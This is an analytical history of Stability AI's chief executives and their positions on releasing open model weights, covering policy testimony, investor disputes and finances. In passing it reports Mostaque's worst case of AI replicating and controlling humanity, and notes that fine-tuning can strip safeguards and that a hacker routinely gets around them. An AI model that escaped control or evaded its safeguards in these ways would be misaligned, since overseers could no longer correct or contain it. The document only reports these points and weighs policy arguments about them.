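# Stability AI's chief executives and their stance on open models, from Emad Mostaque to Prem Akkaraju

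## Emad Mostaque's case for open models, from Stable Diffusion to the Bletchley summit (2019 to November 2023)

Stability AI is a London company that develops generative AI models, which produce images, text, sound or video on request. Its best-known product is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run on a home computer. Emad Mostaque founded the company and led it until March 2024. Two interim co-chief executives followed, and Prem Akkaraju took over in June 2024. Under Mostaque, the company campaigned for open models in Washington and London, and his statements from those years are the baseline for judging how much of his position his successors kept.

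An open model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever conditions the licence sets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. "Open source" is a stricter term that requires a licence letting anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. Mostaque and much of the press called Stable Diffusion open source, although it doesn't meet that standard because its licence forbids certain uses.

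### Stable Diffusion and what a download hands over

Mostaque is a mathematician who worked as an analyst for hedge funds. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, says his son's autism diagnosis motivated him to see whether AI could help review the existing research. Accounts differ on whether the company was founded in 2019 or 2020; The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* gives 2020.

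Mostaque did not build the model that made Stability AI famous. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway, a creative software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. They drew on their earlier research into latent diffusion. In this method, a model learns to turn random noise into a picture, and it needs less computing because it works on a compressed version of the image. The research groups EleutherAI and LAION gave support, and LAION supplied the captioned images for training. Stability AI contributed developers and, above all, the computing power of a cluster of 4,000 high-end Nvidia chips.

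The public release followed in August 2022. The model fitted into a file of a few gigabytes and needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, so a good gaming computer could run it. OpenAI's rival generator, DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's own machines.

The policy argument is about that difference. A hosted service runs on the company's computers, so the company can refuse a request, filter the result or close an account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline indefinitely, study it and pass on copies. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data to change what it does, for example to draw one person's face or produce material that the original handled badly. The developer sees none of this. Stable Diffusion came with an OpenRAIL licence, which allows free use and adaptation but forbids listed harmful uses, and with a classifier that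 removed unwanted images by default. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* pointed out that users could readily adjust the classifier.

In October 2022 Stability AI (2022) announced that it had raised $101 million in a round led by Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. Mostaque used the announcement to argue that AI would fulfil its promise only if it was open to everyone. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Stability AI raises $101M in new funding* (2022) reported a valuation of $1 billion, citing Bloomberg, and said that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded the model.

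Critics had already complained that the company exercised too little control, after reports that people were using Stable Diffusion for pornography and deepfakes. Mostaque replied, in a TechCrunch interview quoted by Sifted, that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity". He was more interested in how many people the technology would reach. He told Sifted that people in India and Thailand would be using it within ten years, most likely through his company's models, since private companies restricted access to theirs. His reply to the complaint is weak because it treats misuse as a fixed result of human nature and doesn't address whether the way a model is released makes misuse worse.

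### The submission to the Senate

Mostaque made a much more careful case the following spring. Stability AI (2023) sent written comments to the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, with a covering letter he signed and dated 13 May. He began from the premise that AI models will form the backbone of the digital economy, so the public needs a way to examine them and a voice in their design. Most of the rest is an argument that only open models provide both.

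Mostaque's first argument for open models was that they allow scrutiny. Outside researchers and regulators who have a model's weights can audit its performance, look for risks, try to explain its outputs and develop fixes. The developer of a closed model might not disclose how the model was trained or how it works, in which case everyone else has to trust the developer. Mostaque also wanted open training datasets, which his argument requires because weights alone reveal little about what a model was trained on.

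Mostaque illustrated the data security argument with a bank that wants AI for customer support. The bank has to check that the model is reliable and may want to train it on customer records. With an open base model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt, it can do both in-house without showing the records to a supplier. In the same way, a hospital or government agency can keep its own model, including the weights, and not rely on a handful of providers. Mostaque called this strategic independence.

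Mostaque argued that open models help competition because few firms can afford to train a base model from scratch, but many can afford to adapt a published one and compete on services and applications. He pointed to press coverage of a Google engineer's warning that open-source technology might beat the company.

Mostaque compared open models to Linux and Android. Linux, an open-source operating system, runs many of the world's web servers and, he noted, parts of US Navy submarines and SpaceX rockets. Android runs on 72 percent of smartphones. He argued that open models would likewise help ensure that US companies developed critical AI infrastructure in the open, though Stability AI itself had its headquarters in London. The comparison works well for reliability and dependence on suppliers, but less well for misuse, because few people worry about who downloads Linux, while the worry about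 an image generator is who has it and what they make with it.

Mostaque did not ask the Senate to leave AI alone. He wanted rules that distinguished between the many parties in an AI system, from the cloud provider to the social media platform, and between models of different risk. He offered five suggestions for consultation:

- Cloud computing providers could report when customers use their services for very large training runs or for running very large models. Larger models may carry a greater risk of misuse by hostile states and others, and they need a great deal of computing.
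- Developers of highly capable models that meet predefined criteria for serious risk could receive guidelines on operational and information security, since "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards".
- Application developers could have to tell users that they are dealing with AI and obtain consent before collecting their data for training. Tools that give medical, financial or legal advice could have to meet performance requirements.
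- AI services could attach provenance metadata, information that records how someone made a file and whether AI was involved, and social media platforms could use it when deciding what to recommend.
- The government could spend more on methods for evaluating models and on public computing, and could fund or buy a base model for public use.

The suggestion about extremely powerful models matters most to the question of openness, and it is the least worked out. A developer whose information security must protect a model's weights from theft can hardly publish them, so the suggestion seems to imply a level of capability above which weights stay private. Mostaque did not say where that level lies, or whether he accepted the implication.

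### The pause letter and the worst case

Although Mostaque ran an AI company, he was worried about the technology. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in developing anything more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. In his covering letter to the senators, Mostaque described the open letter more mildly, as a call for "greater caution", and pointed out that few other AI chief executives had signed it.

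On the weekend of the Senate submission, he gave an interview to the BBC. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*, reported that Mostaque expected AI to behave as in the film *Her*, where it finds humans a bit boring and leaves, but said he could be wrong. In the worst case, he said, AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity", with perhaps a million copies replicating. LBC's *Humans could be controlled by robots, AI firm’s founder warns* (2023) also reports his prediction that some event might soon shock governments into regulating. Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The center's *Statement on AI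 Risk* lists "Emad Mostaque, CEO, Stability AI" among its signatories.

Mostaque defended giving AI away, despite his fear that it would proliferate, by saying that Stability AI built a different kind of AI. He told the Senate that the company worked on practical tools for everyday tasks and was not on "a quest for godlike intelligence". Its first StableLM language models had three billion and seven billion parameters, against 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. The pause letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nothing that Stability AI had published was close to that level, so signing the letter did not contradict releasing Stable Diffusion. Signing also required little sacrifice, since a pause would have stopped his largest competitors and left his own company free to continue. That does not show why he signed, but it makes his signature weak evidence of what he would have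 given up for safety.

Mostaque also told the BBC, "I think there shouldn't have to be a need for trust," and said that those who build in the open should expect criticism when they do things wrong. This is a good answer to the fear that a few companies will hold powerful AI and hide its faults, but a much weaker one to the worst case he had just described, in which nobody is in control.

The reply about size also has problems. Mostaque's Senate submission lists factors that make a model riskier, including customisation with specialised data and connection to other systems such as the internet. Whoever downloads the weights controls both, so a developer who publishes a small model has no say over what others turn it into.

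"Small" described only part of what the company did. In September 2023 its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, gave evidence on language models to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said his colleagues had fine-tuned Llama 2, which he called a "big, powerful open language model", within days of Meta releasing it. For part of August the result was the best-performing open language model in the world, and people downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month. Brooks presented this as a success in building on other people's open models. It also shows that the company was competing for the top of the open rankings four months after its chief executive had presented it to the Senate as a maker of small and practical tools.

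### The objection about recall

Brooks testified alongside Ian Hogarth, an investor who then chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Hogarth had some sympathy for openness. He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, worried that closed systems would make the richest developers richer, and mentioned that he had once sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour.

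Hogarth objected that releasing a model openly can lead to "irreversible proliferation", because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a closed system leaves a government with something close to an off switch. He compared AI with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which scientists confine to secure laboratories. He also said that malicious actors had already fine-tuned some open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. He did not name Stable Diffusion at that point, but the example counts against Mostaque's defence, because these image generators were nowhere near godlike and the harm required no leap in capability. He also reminded the peers that open release is a long-standing business strategy, for Stability AI as for Meta, and "not altruistic".

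Brooks agreed with much of this. "Once the genie is out of the bottle, it is out of the bottle," he said. He added that one company may train an open model, a second adapt it and a third build the product, so that no one is sure who should deal with which risk. He proposed separating three kinds of risk. Bad financial advice from a chatbot is a matter of product safety, and the regulator for the sector should set minimum standards. If a very large model turns out to be able to help design a dangerous biological compound, its developer should have to evaluate it thoroughly before any release. Deliberate misuse of ordinary models lies between these, and Brooks had no single remedy for it, only partial measures by the model's developer, the application provider and the platforms where content spreads.

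The concession on very large models goes further than anything in Mostaque's submission, because it makes openness conditional on evaluating a model before deciding whether to release it. For Hogarth's example, which belongs to the middle group, Brooks could offer only to make misuse harder.

### Bletchley

The same disagreement came up again at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had said that the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". UKTN (2023), which reported this in early October, listed Stability AI among the rumoured guests. The company fit that criterion poorly, given how Mostaque had described it to the Senate, but the UK Government's final list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included it.

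Stability AI announced on 27 October (the date given by BigDATAwire) that Mostaque and Brooks would take part in the Bletchley summit. Mostaque also came into conflict with his investors that month. In the announcement, he said the summit was a chance to ensure AI "benefits all, not just big tech". He credited open technology with a wave of grassroots innovation and promised to press governments to support safety work by everyday researchers as well as corporate laboratories, on both short-term risks and long-term threats. The announcement did not mention the replicating millions from May.

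Mostaque's part in the summit is nearly undocumented. The attendance list names only organisations, and the government's notes on the discussions name only the chairs. Brooks later told the US Senate that Stability AI had participated. No public record of what Mostaque said in the closed sessions has come to light, so none of the views in the official papers can safely be attributed to him.

Those papers do show that participants argued about open models, and on what grounds. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables. Participants in the roundtable on unpredictable advances, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, granted that open models help transparency and research but held, like Hogarth, that a dangerous one is "impossible to withdraw" after release. The scientists' roundtable, led by the government's chief scientific adviser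 Angela McLean, asked in effect for a discussion of open and closed release that was not too heated, and noted that model size matters to it, which is as close as the official record comes to Mostaque's own defence. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which covers about 150 participants over both days, leaves the matter unsettled and lists open source as a topic for future sessions, with safety risks on one side and innovation and transparency on the other.

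Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, told journalists at the summit that open source was "a real conundrum" because it helped academics and start-ups but also let anyone have a huge impact on the world. City AM's *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit* reported that he wanted regulators to begin with the biggest companies. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist whom the summit had put in charge of an international report on the evidence, took a harder line. According to VOI's *Global AI Meeting At Bletchley*, he argued that nobody can release very strong systems openly and still protect the public, because bad actors can modify them.

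On the summit's second day, governments and companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security and society. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The government gives no reason for Stability AI's absence. Publishing open models did not rule a company out, since Meta and Mistral AI had both done so.

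### "Presumptively open"

Stability AI made its fullest case for open models after the summit. In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks reported that developers had downloaded the company's models over 100 million times by November 2023, and cited an estimate that Stable Diffusion had been used to make up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images. He defined an "open" model as any model with publicly available parameters. This definition leaves out licence terms, so a company could tighten them considerably and still call its models open.

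Brooks acknowledged that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse, from disinformation to unlawful deepfakes, and described four safeguards. Developers can make a model safer before release, for instance by removing unsafe images from the training data. Whoever hosts the model can filter requests and results and mark the images as AI-made. Laws against fraud, defamation or abuse apply to users whatever their tools. Other AI systems can detect harmful content or find software flaws before attackers do.

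He admitted that none of these measures is foolproof, and the gaps are clear once people can download the weights. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the filters off, and fine-tuning can undo safety work done before release. Brooks praised fine-tuning because it changes a model's behaviour significantly without much computing, but that also makes it easy for a developer to make a model less safe. The law and detection systems mostly take effect after somebody has already made the harmful image. Removing data before training works better than the other measures, since a person then has to teach the model something it never learned, but Hogarth's example suggests that determined people will do so.

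Brooks asked Congress to weigh three things: how much risk a model adds to what people could already do, how much of that risk the defences remove together, and what society would lose by restricting access. On the evidence available, he wrote, existing AI should remain "a presumptively open technology", a conclusion that did not depend on the defences being perfect. His position allowed for restrictions if the evidence changed, and it did not cover later models. It is defensible on catastrophic risk, where the danger added by the image and language models of 2023 was small or at least unproven. It is weaker on sexual abuse imagery, where harm had already happened and the risk added by the models was harder to dismiss.

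The company's tone towards regulators had shifted a little since the spring. In May Mostaque had proposed disclosure or audit policies under which cloud providers would report large training runs. Brooks now urged caution about mandatory disclosure, notification, audit and licensing requirements, because they would fall hardest on the independent developers and researchers who share open models. The two positions are compatible, since reporting by cloud providers would not necessarily burden independent developers, but Brooks did not repeat Mostaque's proposal.

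## Mostaque's break with investors, his resignation and his later views (June 2023 to 2026)

While Mostaque and Brooks argued for open models in public, the company was running short of money and its largest investors were losing confidence in its founder. Openness had helped attract them. In August 2022 a member of the investment team at Coatue, the New York hedge fund that later co-led the $101 million round, emailed Mostaque to say he was surprised by how few developers of large models were truly open source. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, found the email among hundreds of pages of company documents.

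By the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on the board, had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive. Mathews and Garfinkle could not establish why. The investors also asked Mostaque to raise more money, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, but the funds the company met did not invest. Damaging press coverage did not cause Viswanath's doubts, since the first such report appeared four months later.

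### The Forbes report and the Hodes lawsuit

Forbes published that report in early June 2023. According to Clark's *Stability AI Drama Spotlights VC Accountability*, the report accused Mostaque of misleading potential investors about his background and about partnerships with companies such as Amazon. Some of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion also had complaints. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the original research, told Forbes that Stability AI "jumped on this wagon only later on" and that a company with a huge press department could rewrite history, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023).

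Mostaque denied the allegations in a blog post. The company's launch announcement had credited the lead researchers by name, which partly supports his defence on the question of credit. The allegation about Amazon is harder to settle. Stability AI had a contract with Amazon's cloud division, which its investors examined before investing, but buying computing from Amazon did not necessarily make the company its partner. Forbes also reported in mid-2023 that Stability AI had struggled to pay wages and payroll taxes, and that Amazon had threatened to shut down its servers over unpaid bills. The company denied the report about Amazon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024).

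On 13 July co-founder Cyrus Hodes sued Mostaque in federal court in San Francisco. He alleged that Mostaque had deceived him into selling a 15 percent stake for $100, as Mollman reported in *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (2023). A company spokesperson called the suit "without merit", and in October the company asked the court to throw it out as a case of "seller's remorse", according to Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*.

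Hodes filed another lawsuit in January 2024, in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The fullest account of the sale comes from a ruling there by the judge, Laster (2026), *Opinion Addressing Spousal Communications Privilege*, which sets out the background without making formal findings of fact. The founders incorporated the company in October 2020, with 70 percent for Mostaque and 15 percent each for Hodes and a third co-founder. In July 2021 Hodes asked to leave, believing the company essentially worthless under Mostaque's leadership. The two agreed that the company would buy his shares, but Mostaque bought them himself, paying $80 for 800,000 shares in October 2021 and $20 for the other 200,000 in May 2022.

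Hodes alleges that Mostaque told him before the first sale that the company would turn to climate change, and before the second that it would support a non-profit research group. By May 2022, he says, Mostaque had made significant progress on image generation, signed a multimillion-dollar contract with Amazon and pitched the technology to investors at a valuation of $100 million. The defendants argued that Hodes had his own reasons for selling and now hoped for a windfall, according to Mealey's *Propriety Of $100 Stability AI Stock Sale At Issue In Delaware Briefing* (2024). Hodes's own account supports this in part, because he asked to leave. But someone who thinks little of a company may still want more than $100 for his share once he learns what it is working on, and Hodes says Mostaque hid that from him.

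The Delaware court dismissed two of his five claims, for unjust enrichment and for the value of his work. It allowed the claims for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed, and in June 2026 the two sides were still disputing which documents Mostaque had to hand over. Based on the founding split, the purchase raised Mostaque's stake to 85 percent before outside investors bought in, and his majority later protected him from those investors.

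### Coatue's letter

Relations with the investors cooled almost as soon as the Forbes report appeared. Cash was dwindling again as computing costs rose. Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by the cash position and that some recent figures were inconsistent with earlier discussions.

Both firms left the boardroom that autumn. Lightspeed's Gaurav Gupta gave up his observer's seat over what Bloomberg described as differences about the company's direction. Coatue left on 5 October because Intel was about to invest in Stability AI and Coatue held a significant stake in Intel's rival AMD, as Bergen and Metz explained in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (2023). Intel invested just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

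On 24 October, three days before the company announced that Mostaque would attend the Bletchley summit, Coatue wrote to the company's leadership, calling for him to step down and for the company to begin sale negotiations. Coatue argued that his leadership had prompted senior managers to leave and left the company's finances tenuous. It also asked what the company paid Mostaque and three others, and requested that non-executive directors approve any future bonuses. Mostaque replied that the board had always approved such payments. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, citing Forbes, reports that Lightspeed also pressed for a sale, but the letter that Bloomberg reported and Fortune confirmed was from Coatue.

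Coatue couldn't enforce any of this. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had most of the votes, that he controlled the board and that there was no mechanism for removing him. The other directors were two of his executives and an early investor, Jim O'Shaughnessy. A company spokesperson credited Mostaque's leadership with the company's success and said it was not trying to sell itself. But people familiar with the matter told Bergen and Metz that Stability AI had approached Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, and Jasper, which makes marketing software, about a sale. Cohere declined to talk.

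Coatue's reported complaints did not include open models. One former employee did connect the company's troubles with its openness, recalling that for a long time it was "just giving these models away for free" and looking for revenue elsewhere. But this is mainly a complaint that nobody had built a business around the free models, and Mostaque himself said it would have been "weird" for such a young company to have a defined business strategy. Gupta's differences over direction could have included openness, but no public account describes them.

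### The departures

Coatue's complaint about the managers had some basis. In the year before Mostaque resigned, the company lost its vice presidents for product, engineering, research and development, and applied machine learning. SiliconANGLE also lists David Ha, Stability's former chief researcher, among those who left. Bloomberg reported in August 2023 that a disorganised culture had driven several senior recruits away. Mostaque spoke of a "clash of cultures" and admitted that some leaders had been poor choices, and he said the company had fired them.

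Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team, left in November 2023 for a different reason. He objected to the company's approach to copyright and told Mathews and Garfinkle that its official position on training data did not match his own. His resignation is therefore weak evidence about Mostaque's management or open release, since a company can train on copyrighted work whether or not it publishes the model's weights.

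In March 2024, days before Mostaque resigned, Forbes reported that Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz had left Stability AI. Rombach led the research team, and all three had helped develop Stable Diffusion, the company's best-known model. Their departure was the company's most serious loss of staff, and it came while the company was struggling to pay for its computers.

### The finances at his exit

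When Intel invested, the company was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll. Mostaque wrote in a post on X, later deleted, that revenue had been $1.2 million in August 2023 and would reach $3 million in November.

An internal forecast from October, which Forbes saw and Data Center Dynamics described, put computing costs for 2023 at $99 million. That alone is more than $8 million a month, so the monthly spending figure probably covers only what the company was paying. According to the forecast, the company was $1 million short on Amazon's July bill and planned not to pay $7 million for August at the end of October. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, another cloud provider. Unpaid bills this large make the earlier story about Amazon's threat easier to believe, though they don't prove it.

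Accounts of Stability AI's revenue in early 2024 conflict. The Information's *Stability AI, Facing Cash Crunch, Discusses Sale* reported first-quarter revenue below $5 million, a loss above $30 million, and close to $100 million in outstanding bills to cloud providers and others. Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports* (2024) repeated these figures. *Instability at Stability AI*, a summary that draws on Forbes, gives revenue of $5.4 million for February alone.

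February's revenue cannot exceed that of the quarter it belongs to, so the two figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. The larger one was most likely a forecast, which is how The Decoder, also drawing on Forbes, presents it. In that case the company missed its forecast badly, since less than $5 million over three months is under $1.7 million a month, well below even the $3 million that Mostaque had expected for November. The two figures could also count revenue differently, for instance signed contracts in one and money earned in the other. Either way, the company was losing a great deal of money. By its own count, people had downloaded its models more than 150 million times, but downloads bring in money only when users also pay for something.

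### Why he resigned

Late on Friday 22 March 2024, the company announced that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Two of his executives took over temporarily.

Mostaque gave a political reason for resigning, writing on X that "you can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI" and that he had decided to step down to fix the concentration of power "at Stability & elsewhere". He also said that his shares gave him too much power over the company, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*. He gave Mathews and Garfinkle a more personal explanation, saying that the job was very hard, that there were better chief executives to scale a business, and that he had been thinking about leaving for a month.

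Press accounts emphasized the investors' role in Mostaque's resignation. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, described it as following quarrels with investors and waves of departures. According to The Decoder, Forbes went further and said that he stepped down only after his investors united against him.

Much of this is compatible. Coatue had demanded his resignation in October and he had stayed for five months, so it is believable that the final decision was his. But he couldn't use his majority of the votes to pay cloud bills or make anyone invest. Intel and later the server maker Supermicro had put money in, but the earlier search for a large new round had failed, and the leaked letter made it harder for the company to progress. He could have refused to go, but the company was short of cash and had just lost its best-known researchers.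 "Forced out" is too strong if it means that the investors removed him, but fair if it means that they and the finances left him few good reasons to stay.

The two versions disagree about motive, and Mostaque's is incomplete. Resigning as chief executive and director did not reduce his shareholding, so it did not by itself solve the problem he named. The same majority had also kept him in office when Coatue wanted him gone. His worry about concentrated power predated the resignation and ran through his Senate submission the year before, but it explains what he did next better than it explains why he resigned when he did.

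He later gave another reason in an interview with Shapira, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, apparently from the first half of 2026. He agreed in part that he had come to see image and video generation as a commodity. He said he had also concluded that AI would soon be able to do almost all mental work, and that a few companies would control the systems that taught children or advised governments. He therefore left media to others. This account fits his new project, but he gave it about two years after the event.

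### Decentralised AI and Intelligent Internet

In the week of his resignation, Mostaque described decentralised AI as "national and science/sectoral models", with protocols and infrastructure to connect them. Under him Stability AI gave its models away, but one shareholder controlled the company and a few cloud providers supplied its computing. Decentralised AI, as he uses the term, would go beyond publishing weights and also spread ownership, computing and governance.

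Intelligent Internet, the company he now runs, is his attempt to build this. He told Shapira that it makes open-source AI agents and supporting systems that a state, a community or one person can run for uses such as teaching, health care and government. He wants "state champions" to operate them. Each would be a company whose shares belong to every citizen of the state, much like a locally owned utility. Another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, covers a three-tier design and the use of blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, to help pay for AI as a public good.

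The most concrete product he described is SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, a system of agents that advises on policy. Intelligent Internet is developing it with Saudi Arabia's Future Investment Initiative and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. When a technical report appears, SAGE is meant to work out the report's implications for a country such as Mexico or Rwanda. Mostaque said that dozens of nations were lined up, that the first few dozen institutions would have it around June, and that the whole system would be free to download in September.

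This plan is in tension with Mostaque's warning in the same interview that an AI which scores policies could steer an entire public debate, which is dangerous if people can't trust it. A single engine used by every government would have that kind of influence. Open code lets outsiders inspect the engine and governments run their own copies, but most governments would probably still use the developer's version unchanged.

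### A 50 percent chance of catastrophe

Mostaque puts his "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, at 50 percent, and says he reached this figure around the time he decided to leave Stability AI. He gave Shapira several reasons: developers train most models without teaching them values, these models are moving into critical work, and they increasingly act in groups. He also said that AI could solve most of the world's problems if all goes well. He calls the outcomes "binary", which may be why he settles on even odds, but two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, so the figure is best read as a statement of how worried he is. He said he signed the pause letter in 2023 partly because he needed a break himself and partly because there had been no proper discussion of the risks.

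Such a high estimate makes the charge against open release more pressing, and his newer beliefs weaken the defence he had in 2023, that Stability AI's models were small and practical. He now thinks that superhuman AI needs no more computing power than the world already has, and that an open model with 27 billion parameters is about enough for almost anything "when tuned right". If he is correct, small size no longer makes a model safe to publish, and Hogarth's objection about recall applies to models that many organisations could run themselves.

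Mostaque responds to the danger partly by arguing that containment will fail. He said that weights spread around the world and that people can always hide an AI behind an organisation, so governments will find it ever harder to control access. This may be true in the long run, but a delay can still be worth having, as he recognised when he signed a letter asking for one. He also argues that wide access to AI built for the public gives humanity "a better chance at surviving" than leaving it to a few companies with the wrong incentives. That would require open systems to help defenders more than they help attackers, and he gave Shapira more of a plan for building such systems than evidence that they would do this.

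He also doubts model safeguards in general, because a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator gets around them almost immediately. That is a fair criticism of companies that present a hosted service as safe. Still, such a company can fix a weakness once somebody finds it, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

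## Interim leaders, the June 2024 rescue and Akkaraju's company (March 2024 to December 2026)

When Mostaque resigned in March 2024, the board gave his job to two of his executives while it looked for a permanent successor. They were Shan Shan Wong, the chief operating officer, and Christian Laforte, the chief technology officer. Laforte had moved up from vice president of research only that January, as Smith reported in *Stability AI quietly replaces CTO* (2024).

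Wong and Laforte's mandate was mostly commercial. Jim O'Shaughnessy, the chairman, said he was confident that they would steer the company in developing and commercialising its products. In the same announcement, Stability AI promised to remain "a leader in open multi-modal generative AI", meaning AI that handles several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound. Neither Wong nor Laforte is known to have publicly argued for openness, but they continued to publish models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which was released openly in June, shortly before they handed over.

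### Layoffs and sale talks

In April, Wong and Laforte told staff in a memo that they planned to "reduce our cost-base" and strengthen support from investors and partners. CNBC obtained the memo, and SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI to lay off 10% of its staff* (2024) relayed that 20 people would lose their jobs, most of them in operational roles.

Sifted described a deeper cut, citing one anonymous source who said that all "non-essential" British staff, a majority of the UK team, would go. Both accounts can be right only if that team had fewer than 40 people, which is possible but seems low for a company headquartered in London. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* put the workforce at about 170 in June, against roughly 200 before the layoffs. Both numbers are approximate, but somewhat more than 20 people seem to have left, whether through layoffs or resignations.

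The evidence for the sale talks comes from a single source. On 15 May The Information, citing a person involved, reported that the company had spoken to at least one potential buyer in recent weeks. The next day a spokesperson confirmed an "exclusivity period" with a syndicate of technology investors, according to Reuters' *Stability AI in Talks to Raise Money From Investor Group* (2024). This meant the company had agreed not to negotiate with anyone else for a set time, so by then an investment had taken priority over a sale. Palazzolo, in *Stability AI in Talks to Raise Money From Group Including Sean Parker*, identified two members of the group as Parker, Facebook's first president, and Prem Akkaraju, the former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital.

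### The rescue of June 2024

Akkaraju's interest in the company predated Mostaque's resignation. International Finance's *Stability AI rewrites Hollywood’s rulebook*, which retells a report by Zoë Schiffer in WIRED, traces this interest to a party that Lady Gaga co-hosted in February 2024. An investor in Stability AI, sitting next to Akkaraju, told him to take the company and make it "the Hollywood-friendly AI model". The remark was not a job offer, and the story comes from a profile of the people who ended up in charge, but if it is accurate, at least one investor was imagining the company under someone else several weeks before Mostaque left.

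Stability AI (2024) announced the deal on 25 June. Akkaraju became chief executive and Parker executive chairman, and both invested their own money. The other investors included the venture capital firm Greycroft, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and four firms that had backed the company under Mostaque: Coatue, Lightspeed, Sound Ventures and O'Shaughnessy Ventures.

Stability AI did not disclose how much it raised in June 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) attributed the $80 million figure to one unnamed person familiar with the financing. Sifted's *Stability AI seeks to steady ship with fresh fundraise from WPP* (2025) later cited reports that the company had raised $50 million in 2024 and was looking for another $30 million. Since Stability AI had called the June deal "an initial round", the $50 million may have been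 the first instalment of an $80 million target.

The Information reported that the rescue deal could lower the company's valuation, which had been $1 billion in 2022, and would probably shrink some investors' stakes. Akkaraju later told a Fortune conference that it was a rights offering, in which existing shareholders may buy new shares in proportion to what they already own. Those who don't buy end up with a smaller part of the company. He said Coatue, Lightspeed and Sound Ventures all bought their full allotment, and in some cases more.

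Mostaque's majority had protected him from his investors, and his resignation did not reduce it, but the rescue probably did. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the lawyers for Parker and Akkaraju, described the result as "new leadership and control" in *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024). British filings also support this. According to CompTrack's *STABILITY AI LTD*, Mostaque ceased to be the London company's controller on 28 October 2024, when an American parent, Stability AI, Inc., became its owner. How much of the parent he still holds is not public.

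The new board consisted of Parker, Akkaraju, Dana Settle of Greycroft and Colin Bryant of Coatue. O'Shaughnessy retired as chairman but remained an investor. Every director had invested personally or represented a firm that had. Coatue, which had failed to remove the previous chief executive, had a seat again.

Wong was to remain as chief operating officer and Laforte as chief technology officer, but on 19 August Stability AI (2024) named Hanno Basse to replace Laforte. Basse came from Digital Domain, another visual effects company.

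### What "no debt" means

Stability AI owed its suppliers more than the new investors put in, so it needed debt relief as well as new money to survive. The Drum's *Weekly AI Recap* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that suppliers had agreed to forgive as much as $100 million in unpaid bills and around $300 million in future costs, mostly for cloud computing. Complete Music Update (2024) gave nearly the same figures, citing The Information.

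The $300 million was future spending that the company had committed to. It equals about three years of computing at the $99 million that the company had forecast for 2023. Suppliers could hardly have collected that sum if the company had gone bankrupt, so forgiving it may have cost them much less than $300 million. It is unknown whether they received anything in return, such as shares or a smaller contract. Akkaraju, who led the negotiations before he became chief executive, declined through a spokesperson to explain them to WIRED, according to International Finance.

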